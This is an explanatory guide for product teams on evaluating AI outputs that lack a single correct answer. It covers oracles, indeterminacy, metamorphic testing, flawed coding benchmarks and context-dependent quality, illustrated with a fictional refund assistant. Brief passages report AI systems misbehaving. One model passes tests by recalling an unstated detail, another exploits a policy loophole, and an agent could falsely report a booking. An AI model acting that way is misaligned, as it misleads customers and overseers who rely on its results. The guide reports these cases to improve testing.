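# How Product Teams Can Judge AI Outputs That Have No Single Correct Answer

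## Why many AI outputs have no single correct answer

Many products now contain a large language model, a program that generates text in response to a request. Product teams need to know whether that text is good enough to show users. They find out with evaluations, or evals, which are repeatable tests of what an AI system does with given inputs. Some outputs, such as a sum or a delivery date, are easy to judge because they are either right or wrong. Replies to customers, summaries, plans and designs are harder to judge because several quite different outputs can do the job, and competent people can disagree about which is best.

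A fictional online shop uses an AI assistant to draft replies to refund requests. The shop accepts returns within 30 days. A customer asks for a refund on a kettle that arrived 41 days ago, which works but which she no longer wants. The assistant produces two drafts. The first tells her in three sentences that the return period ended eleven days ago, that the shop cannot refund the kettle, and that she can write back with questions. The second begins by expressing regret that the kettle disappointed her, then explains the 30-day limit, declines the refund and adds that the manufacturer's guarantee still covers faults.

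Both drafts follow the policy. The manager who handles complaints prefers the short one because, in her experience, customers tend to argue with a long, soft refusal. The manager responsible for repeat business prefers the long one because this message may determine whether the customer comes back. Each can see the other's point, and neither has misread anything. To use the kettle request in an evaluation, the team has to decide what to judge the assistant's reply against.

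### What a test presupposes

In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether an output is correct. It can be a rule, a person, or a reference answer, which is a stored example of a correct output that testers compare with new ones. Without an oracle, testers can't tell whether an output passes the test.

In 1982, Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-testable Programs* called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, meaning no way to check whether its output is correct, or if an oracle is possible in theory but working out the correct output is too difficult in practice. Her examples included programs that people write because they do not know the answer. Despite the label, testers can still check such programs with a partial oracle, because they can often recognise a wrong result without knowing the right one. Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*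 gives the example of multiplying 1.465732 by 2.74312. Few people know the answer offhand, but anyone can reject 7,000,000.

In the kettle example, too, the two managers cannot agree on the best reply, but both would immediately reject a draft telling the customer that her refund is on its way.

Even a usable oracle is sometimes wrong. Kaner distinguishes misses, where a faulty result passes, from false alarms, where a sound one fails. If the shop's oracle is a rule that every refusal must contain the words "30 days", it would pass a draft that quotes the limit and then grants the refund anyway. It would also fail a draft that instead gives the exact date the return period ended, even though that date is arguably more useful to the customer. Kaner therefore treats oracles as heuristics, which help a tester decide but are sometimes wrong.

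There is a difference, though, between the multiplication and the kettle. The multiplication has one right answer (about 4.02) whether or not the tester has worked it out. With the kettle, the managers could know everything about the case and still have two good replies in front of them. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, makes both complaints about software built on language models. Labelling enough correct answers by hand is too expensive, and the people doing the labelling may not agree on what "correct" looks like. More money would help with the expense. It would not make the labellers agree. (Terragni's own proposal, metamorphic testing, checks how outputs should change when the input changes, and so needs no stored answers.)

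### Randomness is a separate problem

Language models usually choose each successive piece of text partly by chance, so the same request can produce different replies. This randomness differs from indeterminacy, which means that several outputs, or several verdicts on one output, are acceptable. Terragni lists the two as distinct properties of language models, but they occur together in daily work and are easy to confuse. *Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 19 practitioners who build products on language models, treats non-determinism and the lack of an agreed right answer as one difficulty. One interviewee described outputs that worked "two times in five". A team can't tell from that figure alone whether the system fails at random on a task with a clear answer or produces outputs that please some colleagues and not others.

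A question can have a single correct answer even if the assistant's output varies between runs. If ten runs calculate how long ago the kettle arrived, and nine get 41 days while the tenth gets 40, the tenth is wrong. A request for a joke has no single correct answer, even if the program prints the same joke every time.

Language models often give similar answers even when a request has many good ones. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to each of 25 models, 50 times over, at high randomness settings. In 79% of cases, the 50 responses had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where randomly paired responses score between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models mostly described time as a river, with a smaller group of responses describing it as a weaver. That agreement doesn't make "river" the correct metaphor.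 Similarly, if a shop runs its assistant fifty times and gets fifty near-identical refusals, it learns how the assistant tends to respond, but not whether a different refusal would have been as good.

Randomness affects verdicts too. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when AI models scored the same response ten times, at least one rating in five differed from the score the model gave most often. Averaging repeated scores reduces this noise. But the two managers' disagreement is not noise of this kind. They would probably rank the drafts the same way next week, and the shop can't find out which of them to follow by asking them again.

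### Four sources of indeterminacy

Indeterminacy has at least four sources, and one refund request can involve several of them. (Research on AI graders covers much of the same ground: Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate when ambiguity or principled disagreement leaves more than one "correct" rating.)

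**Many acceptable outputs.** Both kettle drafts accurately tell the customer where she stands, and it would be easy to write ten more that do. Requests like this are common. Jiang and colleagues took 37,426 short English queries that people had sent to a chatbot and had a language model sort them by whether they allowed one valid response or several. The model classified 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed. These counts depend on the model's classification, and more than half of the open-ended queries involved creative writing, so a refund desk would get a different mix. For a smaller sample, they also collected 25 human ratings of each response. Raters often disagreed about which of two responses was better, and competing responses often had similar average ratings. A team that scores replies by how closely they resemble one reference answer will give low scores to good replies that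 differ from it.

**Missing information.** Suppose a customer asking for a refund says only that she bought her kettle "about a month ago". She is entitled to a refund on day 29 but not on day 32. The assistant could reasonably ask for the order number or explain what happens in each case. Once someone looks up the purchase date, there is only one correct refund decision.

Information from the developer can also be missing. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. It defines underspecification as leaving out essential requirements so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. In its example, a travel assistant's prompt covers tone and forbids bookings but doesn't mention visas, so some itineraries include a visa reminder and others do not. In the shop example, the prompt may not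 mention the manufacturer's guarantee, and the policy may not specify whether the 30 days run from the order or from delivery.

**Principled disagreement.** Another customer is also at day 41, but explains that she spent three of those weeks in hospital. The policy contains nothing about exceptions. One manager wants the standard refusal, arguing that customers who explain their troubles should not be treated better than those who don't. The other wants a reply that refers the case to a supervisor. More facts would not resolve this, because the managers agree on the facts but disagree about how to weigh equal treatment against compassion.

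Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) give a medical example in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. A user reports tiredness and trouble concentrating, and three principles apply: be accurate, refer people to experts, and reduce anxiety. Each is desirable, but the preferred reply depends on how a judge ranks them. The example is an illustration, not an experiment, but the argument behind it has a long history in law. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Ronald Dworkin disputed how much discretion judges must have where the law gives no clear direction. Dworkin argued that principles, unlike rules, do not apply in an all-or-nothing way; they have weight, and someone has to weigh them against each other. Buyl and colleagues conclude that whoever grades AI outputs has this kind of discretion whenever principles conflict, even if no one has noticed.

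**People may not have formed their criteria yet.** A manager dislikes a refusal that ends by thanking the customer for being part of the shop's family, though she had no view on the matter that morning. By the fifth such reply, she can say that a refusal should contain no marketing. Thirteen of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had trouble establishing what to assess and what counts as good. One of them called this the toughest part of evaluation and admitted, "I don't know what good looks like" before a release. Both managers in the hospital case already know what they want, but here people form or change their standards while grading, which researchers call criteria drift.

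### From a quality to a standard

Colleagues who disagree about whether a reply is good may disagree about which quality to assess, how to observe it, or how much of it is enough. Van der Maden and colleagues use four terms to distinguish these questions. A construct is the quality a team wants to assess, before anyone decides how to measure it. A measurement is a procedure that makes the construct observable. A metric is a measurement that produces a number. A criterion is a stated standard that an output must meet to count as good on that quality.

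The shop can apply all four to clarity. As a construct, clarity means that the customer understands the decision and knows how it affects her. To measure this, the team gives the draft reply to a colleague who has not seen the case and asks what the shop decided, why, and what the customer can do next. The metric is the number of questions the colleague answers correctly, from zero to three. The criterion is that a reply must score three.

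The team could have chosen differently at every step after the first. For example, it could have counted how many customers write back confused, or asked customers to rate the reply. Van der Maden and colleagues observe that "helpfulness" can likewise turn into task completion, satisfaction scores or quality ratings, each of which captures one aspect of it and may miss the rest. A measurement doesn't have to become a metric, since a complaints manager's written opinion of a draft is a measurement without a number. The criterion is also a choice. Van der Maden and colleagues give an example that applies to a whole set of results: a system's F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds, must exceed 0.95. Somebody had to decide how much error was tolerable, because the definition of F1 doesn't set that threshold.

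One of their interviewees described trouble at two of these points in the same company. In a meeting about evaluation, designers, product managers and engineers turned out to be "all talking about completely different things". They settled on "groundedness", meaning whether an answer rests on the documents the client supplied, largely because it was the option they objected to least. The next question was "If we get a groundedness score of 0.5, what do we do?", and nobody would answer it. The company had a construct and a metric, but no criterion that anyone was prepared to act on.

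The four terms also help to pinpoint the managers' disagreement over the kettle. Both drafts would probably score three out of three for clarity. The managers could agree on that construct, its measurement and its criterion, and pass both drafts, but still prefer different ones because they disagree about brevity and warmth.

### How far better specification helps

A sceptical engineer might argue that a correct answer does exist and the shop just hasn't specified it yet. Red Hat, which sells tools for evaluating AI, comes close to this view in a blog post. It says that software made out of prompts still lacks a clear definition of correctness, and that supplying one is the key to the software's value.

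*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 60 people, in three groups of 20, labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group was asked for its personal feelings about each post, the second received detailed guidelines, and the third received a short definition of hate speech. Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Kappa was 0.20 in the first group, 0.78 in the second and 0.15 in the third. Detailed guidelines can therefore produce substantial agreement on a task that looks subjective. The third group's low score suggests that a one-line instruction such as "be helpful" will not do much to improve agreement.

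But the guidelines got annotators to apply one belief about hate speech consistently, which is how Röttger and colleagues describe the result. Guidelines based on a competing belief might have produced the same kappa with different labels. High agreement shows that people can follow the standard, but it doesn't show whether the standard is right.

For a shop, this is often enough. It can decide that every refusal must mention the manufacturer's guarantee, which makes any refusal without it wrong. It can settle the other question by writing "from delivery" into the returns policy. Stating requirements also helps because behaviour the prompt doesn't ask for can change when the model is updated. When Yang and colleagues tested 60 plausible requirements on three tasks, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases, but this was fragile. After one update of OpenAI's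 GPT-4o, outputs became 14% less likely to mention customer support where the prompt had not asked for it. The engineer is right that teams leave a good deal unspecified that they could easily settle.

Röttger and colleagues concede that guidelines have gaps, and making guidelines longer does not close them all. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three AI graders the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document on how the company's models should behave, and had them judge whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Any two graders agreed on roughly 70% of the responses, and kappa for the three was 0.42. One response gave a simplified example of how a bank assesses loans. One grader passed it because it was openly educational, and another failed it because it lacked a disclaimer about financial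 advice. Zhang and colleagues checked such disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the principles rather than to oversight. They had designed their scenarios to force a choice between two values, so everyday requests should cause less disagreement, but hard cases like these are the ones for which a team would consult a specification.

Some of the trouble came from conflicting principles. When a request might serve legitimate research or might do harm, answering it broke the safety rules and refusing it broke the instruction to assume good intentions. A shop creates a similar conflict on a smaller scale when it tells its assistant both to be brief and to explain every option. In other cases, the specification was too easy to satisfy. All of OpenAI's models refused to explain how to build a firearm for self-defence. Some went on to suggest safer ways for the user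 to protect themselves and others offered nothing, but the graders passed them all. As with the kettle drafts, a specification can rule out bad replies and still allow many passable ones that differ in quality.

Putting every requirement in the prompt can also make a model follow them less reliably. Yang and colleagues found that models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements at once, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama 3.3. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones can probably manage longer lists, though no model can satisfy two requirements that exclude each other. This limit applies to instructing the assistant, not to judging it, so the shop can leave out of the prompt a requirement that the assistant usually meets anyway and keep it in the evaluation in case that changes.

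The shop cannot specify criteria that people have not yet formed, such as an objection that its manager will discover only when reading the replies.

Even if a best reply to each customer exists, as the engineer could still argue, the team can't test the assistant against a reply nobody can identify. One of the two kettle drafts may leave this customer better disposed to the shop, but if nobody can tell which, the assistant falls under Weyuker's second condition. The team would then have to test it by the same partial means as if there were no correct answer.

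## Separating what can be checked from what must be judged

The two managers disagree about the length and warmth of the kettle reply, but neither would accept a wrong decision, a wrong price or a false statement about the guarantee. If the team treats "quality" as one thing, their disagreement can delay the whole evaluation, including the parts that a short program could check.

### Sorting the requirements

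The team starts by stating what the product should do. For the shop, this might be to give every customer who asks for a refund a correct, clear and considerate answer. That goal is too broad to test directly, so the team splits it into requirements until a reply could meet any one of them and still fail the others. "Correct" becomes several requirements, because a reply can apply the returns policy properly and still misquote the price.

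For each requirement, the team then asks how it would find out whether a reply met it. A program can check some requirements by comparing the reply with a record or a written rule. For others, people who know the subject can read the reply separately and reach the same verdict. On some requirements, informed people reasonably differ. Others can't be judged from the reply at all, because the answer depends on what the customer does next. The table sorts eight requirements for the fictional shop.

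| Requirement | Group | How the shop finds out |
|---|---|---|
| The decision follows the 30-day policy | Checkable by rule | Compare the decision with the delivery date in the order record |
| Any refund amount equals what the customer paid | Checkable by rule | Compare the amount with the payment record |
| The reply announces a refund only if the shop has issued one | Checkable by rule | Look for the refund in the payment system |
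| The reply recognises whether the customer is reporting a fault or has changed their mind | Settled by experts who converge | Two experienced support agents read the request separately |
| Statements about the customer's legal rights are accurate | Settled by experts who converge | Two people trained in consumer law read the reply separately |
| The tone suits the customer's situation | Open to reasonable difference | Several people judge, and the team keeps a record of where they differ |
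| The reply refers a hardship case to a supervisor when the case deserves it | Open to reasonable difference | Managers judge against a stated criterion |
| The customer does not have to write again about the same request | Known only from later results | Count repeat messages over the following weeks |

The hardest part is telling whether experts will agree or reasonably differ. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that in a good task, two domain experts would independently reach the same pass/fail verdict. The shop can apply this test literally by giving the same requests to two support agents who do not confer. They might disagree about a customer who writes that the kettle "never really worked for me", which could mean that it was faulty or that the customer was disappointed with it. The team can settle this with a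 rule that the assistant should ask. If the agents still disagree once the wording is clear and they have the facts, as the managers did about the customer who had been in hospital, the requirement is one on which experts can reasonably differ.

Anthropic advises refining any task on which experts disagree, because ambiguity in a task becomes noise in the results. This is sound advice for tests that must return pass or fail. But if the shop applied it to everything, it would have to drop the hospital case or pretend to have settled it.

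Requirements can move from the group that needs judgment to the group that can be checked. Once the shop writes "from delivery" into its policy, a program can count the days. A written policy on hardship would let a program check referrals too, but the managers would lose some discretion they may want to keep.

Before a program can check a reply against the rules, it must work out what decision the reply contains. This is hard because an assistant can word a refusal in many ways, and the word "refund" appears in both refusals and approvals. The easiest solution is for the assistant to record its decision in a separate field next to the reply, as "refund", "refuse" or "refer". A program checks the field against the policy. A person, or an automated judge (an AI model that grades another system's outputs), then only has to confirm that the reply matches the field.

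Anthropic's guide includes a sample evaluation that combines methods in a similar way, for an agent handling a frustrated customer's refund request. Programs check that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the refund was no more than 100, that the system shows the refund as processed, and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. An automated judge assesses whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and relied on the policy it had looked up. The check on the system's final state is worth copying, because an agent can tell a customer that a flight is booked when the database contains no reservation. The sample doesn't measure what the customer did afterwards, because it is meant to run before real customers are involved.

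Descript, whose agent helps people edit videos, built its evaluations around a similar division. According to Anthropic, it used three dimensions: "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well". These are ordered roughly from easiest to check to most dependent on judgment. To take invented examples, a program can compare a project before and after an edit to see whether a clip the user never mentioned has disappeared. Judging whether the agent cut "the slow part" requires knowing what the user meant, and two good editors might disagree about whether the result is well paced.

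Descript's team first graded outputs by hand, then moved to automated judges that use criteria the product team wrote. People periodically recalibrate these judges. The team runs one set of tests for quality and another for regressions, meaning things that used to work but no longer do. Anthropic expects a regression suite to pass nearly 100% of the time and a quality suite to start low, so a team that averaged the two together could easily overlook a few lost clips.

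### Catching outputs that must be wrong

When no rule identifies the right reply, the shop can still use partial oracles to reject some of the wrong ones. The simplest is a property check, which looks at one output for something that no acceptable output could contain, such as a refund larger than the purchase price, a delivery date in the future, or a leftover placeholder where the customer's name should be. These checks take almost no effort to run and need no reference answers. But passing them proves little, since a rude refusal sent to a customer on day 12 would pass them all.

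Metamorphic testing compares outputs with each other. The tester takes an input, changes it in a known way, runs the system on both versions and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a metamorphic relation as an implication:

R_i(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), f(x₂))

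Here f is the system under test, x₁ is the original input and x₂ is the changed one. Whenever the relation R_i holds between the inputs, R_o must hold between the outputs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that this is a necessary condition for correctness. A violation therefore signals a fault even if nobody knows the right answer, but meeting the condition doesn't show that either answer is right.

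Two relations suit the refund assistant. The decision must stay the same if the team changes only the customer's name, and it must change if the team moves the purchase from day 29 to day 31. The date relation holds only for customers who have changed their minds, because a customer with a faulty kettle may have rights on either day. An assistant that had the policy backwards, refusing on day 29 and paying on day 31, would still satisfy both relations. The shop knows the right answer on those two days, so it should also check the decisions directly.

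The name relation is more useful when the shop has no right answer to compare with. The managers can't agree on what to do for the customer who was in hospital, but they would agree that the decision shouldn't depend on whether her name is Smith or Okafor. The team can test that today without settling what the decision should be.

In these tests, the team should compare the decisions in the outputs rather than their wording. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a set of stress tests for AI agents, does this by pairing task descriptions that should lead to the same final state, such as a booked meeting, regardless of the steps the agent takes or how it phrases its answer.

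In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) describe a fault that this method caught in GPT-4o. They gave the model a sentence explaining that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and asked it what features glaciers form, based only on that sentence. The model correctly answered "unknown". When they added random spaces to the text, it answered "cirque", and this change revealed the fault without anyone having to label either answer.

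In their main study, Cho and colleagues measured how well this works at scale. They applied 36 relations to four language tasks and three models, in about 560,000 tests. On average, the outputs broke the relation 18% of the time, ranging from 0% to 80% depending on the relation. They checked more than 900 of these violations by hand and found that 62% were real faults and 38% were false alarms.

Because the study used datasets with known answers, Cho and colleagues could also see what the method missed. In about 27% of tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation still held, often because the model made a similar mistake on both inputs. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the relation broke, so the method flagged a little over a quarter of the wrong answers. In another 11%, the relation broke although the original answer was right. Some of these violations were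 false alarms, and some exposed a fault in the second answer that testing the original inputs alone would have missed.

The models in the study (GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2) are old, and current ones would probably break fewer relations. The false alarms had more to do with the testing than with the models. Sometimes the change to the input altered its meaning, as when a simulated misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul". Sometimes the program that compared outputs failed to recognise that two different answers were both acceptable, such as "son" and "successor" for how Charles II was related to Charles I. Tasks with a few fixed answers did not have this comparison problem, which is another reason for the shop to record each decision in a field with three possible values.

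Randomness causes fewer of these violations than one might expect. When Cho and colleagues reran each failing test nine times, 62% of the tests failed in at least six of the ten total runs, and 28% failed in all ten. If a shop finds that its AI treats a customer differently when the test changes the customer's name, the shop should still repeat the test a few times before blaming the name.

Terragni suggests that teams begin with five to ten relations specific to their system, rerun them whenever the model or the prompt changes, and watch the failure rate. False alarms are less of a problem this way, because if roughly the same number occur in each run, a jump in the failure rate from one version to the next is still informative, even though an individual failure may not be.

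### When the check is wrong

Someone has to decide what an automatic pass-or-fail test compares, so the test is less objective than it looks. Automatic tests have a longer history in programming than anywhere else in AI evaluation, so we can see there how often that decision goes wrong.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real open-source projects. A model receives a problem description and the project's code, and its solution passes if it satisfies hidden tests, which come from the developers' own fix. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems and discarding the faulty ones. In February 2026, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports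 that 59.4% of the 138 had material flaws in the tests or the problem description.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that were too narrow. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description, so a programmer could fix the problem completely and still fail by choosing another name. Another 18.8% had tests that were too broad. One of these problems came from a change that had fixed three faults, but its description covered only one. Models often fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two. OpenAI explains in a separate post that developers write such tests to validate one specific change, not to set a standard for every possible solution.

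OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, so 59.4% overstates the share of flawed problems in the whole set. But that rate still means about 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% or so of the full 500 are flawed. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated 5% to 10%.

Bad tests can also inflate a model's score. A test that depends on an unstated detail favours models that have seen the answer before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

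Reference answers can be wrong too, even when experts write them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents' final answers to 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems with the answers of the specialists who supplied them. The researchers initially marked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems it had solved. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions to these problems, and the model's answers all proved right after the specialists corrected them. Its final score was 49 out of 50. Two of the questions also left a convention unspecified, so the researchers widened the grading key to accept each convention the agents had used.

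A shop should likewise recheck both answers when a capable assistant disagrees with a stored one. But if the team rechecks only the disagreements, it can only raise the assistant's score, because it won't find the cases where the expert and the assistant made the same mistake. Rechecking a few randomly chosen passes as well takes little work and removes that bias.

A harder case comes from τ2-bench, a benchmark that tests AI agents on simulated customers of businesses such as shops and airlines. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while booking a flight. The model failed the test as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. An airline might disagree. Suppose the shop refunds any replacement item within 30 days of its delivery, and the assistant tells the kettle customer to ask for an exchange and then return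 the new kettle. She gets her money, and the shop pays for a return that its policy was meant to exclude. The test can't determine whether that is a good reply, so someone at the shop has to read it and decide, and then either close the loophole or correct the test.

Tests can also be too easy to pass. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked software maintainers to review AI-written changes to their own projects as they would review a colleague's. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes across three projects, according to the news site The Decoder. METR (2026) found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. METR therefore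 doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the agents could do, but it does show that a pass rate can differ widely from the expert judgement it is meant to represent.

FrontierCode is an attempt to write that judgement into the test. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 maintainers build tasks from their own projects, at over 40 hours per task. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one task that asked for a new function to print warnings. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was the same either way, so an ordinary test would have passed the code. It failed the maintainer's criteria because, if anyone later changed where the function sent its text, only the first line of these warnings would go to the new place.

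The second version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has 43% more criteria that a solution must meet to score anything. Many of them concern thoroughness, which means doing what the request leaves unsaid but a careful programmer would work out, such as fixing the same fault in neighbouring code. The reviewers also examined the reference solutions more closely. In 80% of tasks, the reference solution now differs from the change the project originally accepted, up from 60% in the first version. One automated audit found a security hole in the accepted code.

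Cognition tests unstated behaviour on purpose, on the grounds that users want agents to work from informal requests. OpenAI's audit counted such tests as flaws, and Anthropic's guide likewise recommends that everything a grader checks should be clear from the task description. These positions are closer than they look, because the solver in OpenAI's example had no way of knowing about the two missing faults, whereas an agent reading the code could find the neighbouring one. A fair standard for the shop would be whether a competent new employee, given the same policy, order record and message, would have known what to do. By that standard, the assistant should notice when a customer mentions in passing that the lid doesn't close, but it shouldn't lose marks for leaving out a goodwill voucher that nobody told it about.

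Lu and colleagues also describe how they tested their own tests, and a small team can copy the method in an afternoon. The person who wrote a task first acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a plainly inadequate solution. They then write a sound solution that looks quite different from the reference answer and see whether it fails. In the shop example, the dishonest solution might put "refuse" in the decision field but include a letter so vague that the customer expects a refund. The sound but unusual solution might refuse the refund in a single sentence, with no apology.

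### Making the output easier to check

Husain (2026), in *“It’s Hard to Eval” Is a Product Smell*, argues that teams should often change the output before looking for ways to test it. Husain advises companies on evaluation, and the objection he hears most is that a product is too hard to evaluate. He replies that if the team can't easily verify an output, users usually can't either, and that in the worst case users have to redo the work themselves.

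One of Husain's examples is a data agent that answers business questions. When asked for a product's net revenue last quarter, it replies only "$4.21M", so the only way to check the figure is to calculate it again. In his redesign, the agent also shows which definition of net revenue it used and which colleague's earlier analysis it adapted. It warns that the $0.7 million it deducted for returns is an estimate, because the quarter's returns are not yet in the system. Users can also open the full working and rerun each step.

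Another client had built a tool that writes physical education lessons for schoolteachers from scratch, and the founder wanted to know how to evaluate them. Husain suggested that the tool start from a plan other teachers already use and mark what it changed. His sketch has two edits, one to fit a 45-minute class and one to match the available equipment, and the teacher can accept or reject each. The team then only has to judge whether the tool chose a sensible plan to start from and whether each edit respects the teacher's constraints, instead of grading whole lessons.

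The third product used a patient's records to write medical reports for injury claims, often more than fifty pages long. The doctor who signs such a report is accountable for it, and checking it could take as long as writing it. Husain accepted that the report would stay hard to verify, and advised the founder to build a research assistant instead. It would pull facts from the records, link each one to its page and point out contradictions, such as a leg test that one examiner recorded as positive and another as negative. The doctor would resolve these first, and the tool would then assemble the report from findings the doctor had already reviewed.

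Husain reduces the approach to four questions, and they work for the refund assistant too.

1. What does the user actually need to check? The employee who sends the reply needs to know that the decision is right and that the stated reason is true.
2. What trusted thing can they compare it with? The shop has the order record and its own returns policy.
3. What signals do experts use? An experienced support agent might look first for any mention of a fault, and then at whether the customer has written before.
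4. What smaller units can they accept, edit or reject? The decision, the explanation and the closing sentence can each stand alone.

The answers suggest a different screen, which shows the employee four items above the draft: the kettle arrived 41 days ago, the limit is 30 days, the customer reports no fault, and the assistant proposes to refuse. Each item links to its source. The employee can now spot a wrong delivery date in seconds, and the team can test every item by rule or by asking two support agents. The managers may still disagree about warmth, but only in a sentence or two at the start and end of the letter.

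Linked evidence helps only if employees look at it. An employee who sees a link to the order record may open it, or may take the link as a sign that the facts are already correct. Husain draws on experience with clients and gives no measurements of which happens, so a shop that relies on its employees to catch errors should test this itself. It could run a training exercise in which some drafts contain planted mistakes, such as a delivery date that doesn't match the record. One group of employees would see only the drafts, and another would also see the linked evidence. If the evidence leads people to check, the second group will catch more of the mistakes without rejecting more of the sound drafts. If it only reassures them, they will approve drafts faster and catch no more mistakes. Surveying employees about their confidence wouldn't distinguish the two results, because confidence would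 probably rise in both cases.

Husain also suggests that a product can hide supporting details by default once users trust it, which keeps the screen tidy. But that trust is based on how the assistant behaved in the past, and a model update can introduce mistakes that users have never seen. The shop would do well to show the details again after each update, at least until it has repeated the exercise.

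### Keeping the requirements that are hard to measure

The shop could automate its three rule checks within days and soon report a pass rate. But an assistant that answered the hospital customer with a curt one-line refusal would pass all three checks. The danger is that people will gradually equate quality with the pass rate because it is the only number available.

In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen compares companies that build only applications whose results they can measure to someone searching for a lost key under a lamppost because the light is better there. A team can do the same thing within a single product by choosing only requirements it can measure. Where teams can test directly whether a system did its job, Huyen says, they should, but it is a mistake to drop the requirements they can't test that way.

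When teams drop a requirement, they usually do it by replacing it with something easier to count. The shop can't know before release whether customers will have to write again, so someone proposes checking that replies are under 100 words, on the theory that short replies are clear. The manager responsible for repeat business believes the opposite, and neither side has evidence yet. The team can keep the word count as a guess to test later against the number of repeat messages. Until then, the original requirement should stay on the list, marked "not yet known", and appear in every report next to the pass rate.

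## How users and context change what counts as good

The shop can't apply some of the requirements on its list until it specifies which customer a reply is for. "The tone suits the customer's situation" is an obvious example, but clarity depends on the customer just as much.

Suppose two people each ask for a refund on the same model of kettle 41 days after delivery because they no longer want it. One is a first-time customer. The other manages holiday flats, orders from the shop most months and bought the kettle for the business. Both requests are past the shop's 30-day limit, so it refuses them. The assistant drafts this reply: "Delivered 41 days ago, limit 30, so we can't issue a credit note. For faults, claim on the manufacturer's guarantee."

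The draft is close to ideal for the trade customer. She wants to know whether to expect a credit note (the document that records money a supplier owes back to a business) so that she can close the entry in her accounts, and she learns this from the first sentence. The first-time buyer may never have seen the term. She could reasonably conclude that she can't have a credit note but might still get her money back, and she may wonder why the shop mentions faults when she didn't report one. The team's clarity test, in which a colleague reads the draft and answers three questions, could give different scores depending on whether the colleague works in accounts or joined the company last week.

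A longer draft that explains the return period and how it differs from the guarantee would suit the first-time buyer, but the trade customer would have to search it for the one line she needs.

These two customers differ mainly in expertise and purpose, but what a customer already knows about the case matters too. Someone who was told about the 30-day limit yesterday, and has written back to ask about the guarantee, will take a second explanation of the limit as a sign that nobody read her message. Stakes change how much checking a reply deserves. If the trade customer had bought forty kettles, the shop might want an employee to confirm the refusal before sending it, even if the wording stayed the same. Culture affects what sounds polite. A reply in German has to use either the formal or informal "you", and customers differ about which one they expect from a shop.

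Quality can depend on the reader without being arbitrary. Most people would probably agree that the credit-note draft is the worse of the two once they know the reader is a first-time buyer. Researchers can test whether judges agree more when they know who is asking.

### When judges learn who is asking

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, includes the example question "Is coffee good for you?" A positive answer about antioxidants may suit most people but not someone with high blood pressure, and a judge who sees only the question has to guess who asked it.

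Malaviya and colleagues drew 3,580 requests from five datasets for testing language models. Three models all classified the same 1,881 requests as needing more context. For each of these, a model wrote an average of about nine follow-up questions, each with several possible answers. A request for a five-day itinerary in Switzerland, for instance, led to questions about budget, preferred activities and travelling companions. Choosing one answer to each question produced a description of one plausible user.

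Judges then compared responses from two models and picked the better one or called a tie. In one condition, neither the judges nor the models received the description of the user. In another, only the judges received it, and in the third, the models also received it before responding. Three people judged the responses to each of 100 requests for every pair of models in every condition, and five automated judges compared the same pairs. The table shows the average share of judges who agreed with the majority.

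| Models compared | Judges | Nobody sees the context | Only judges see it | Judges and models see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| | Automated | 68.0% | 78.3% | 74.5% |
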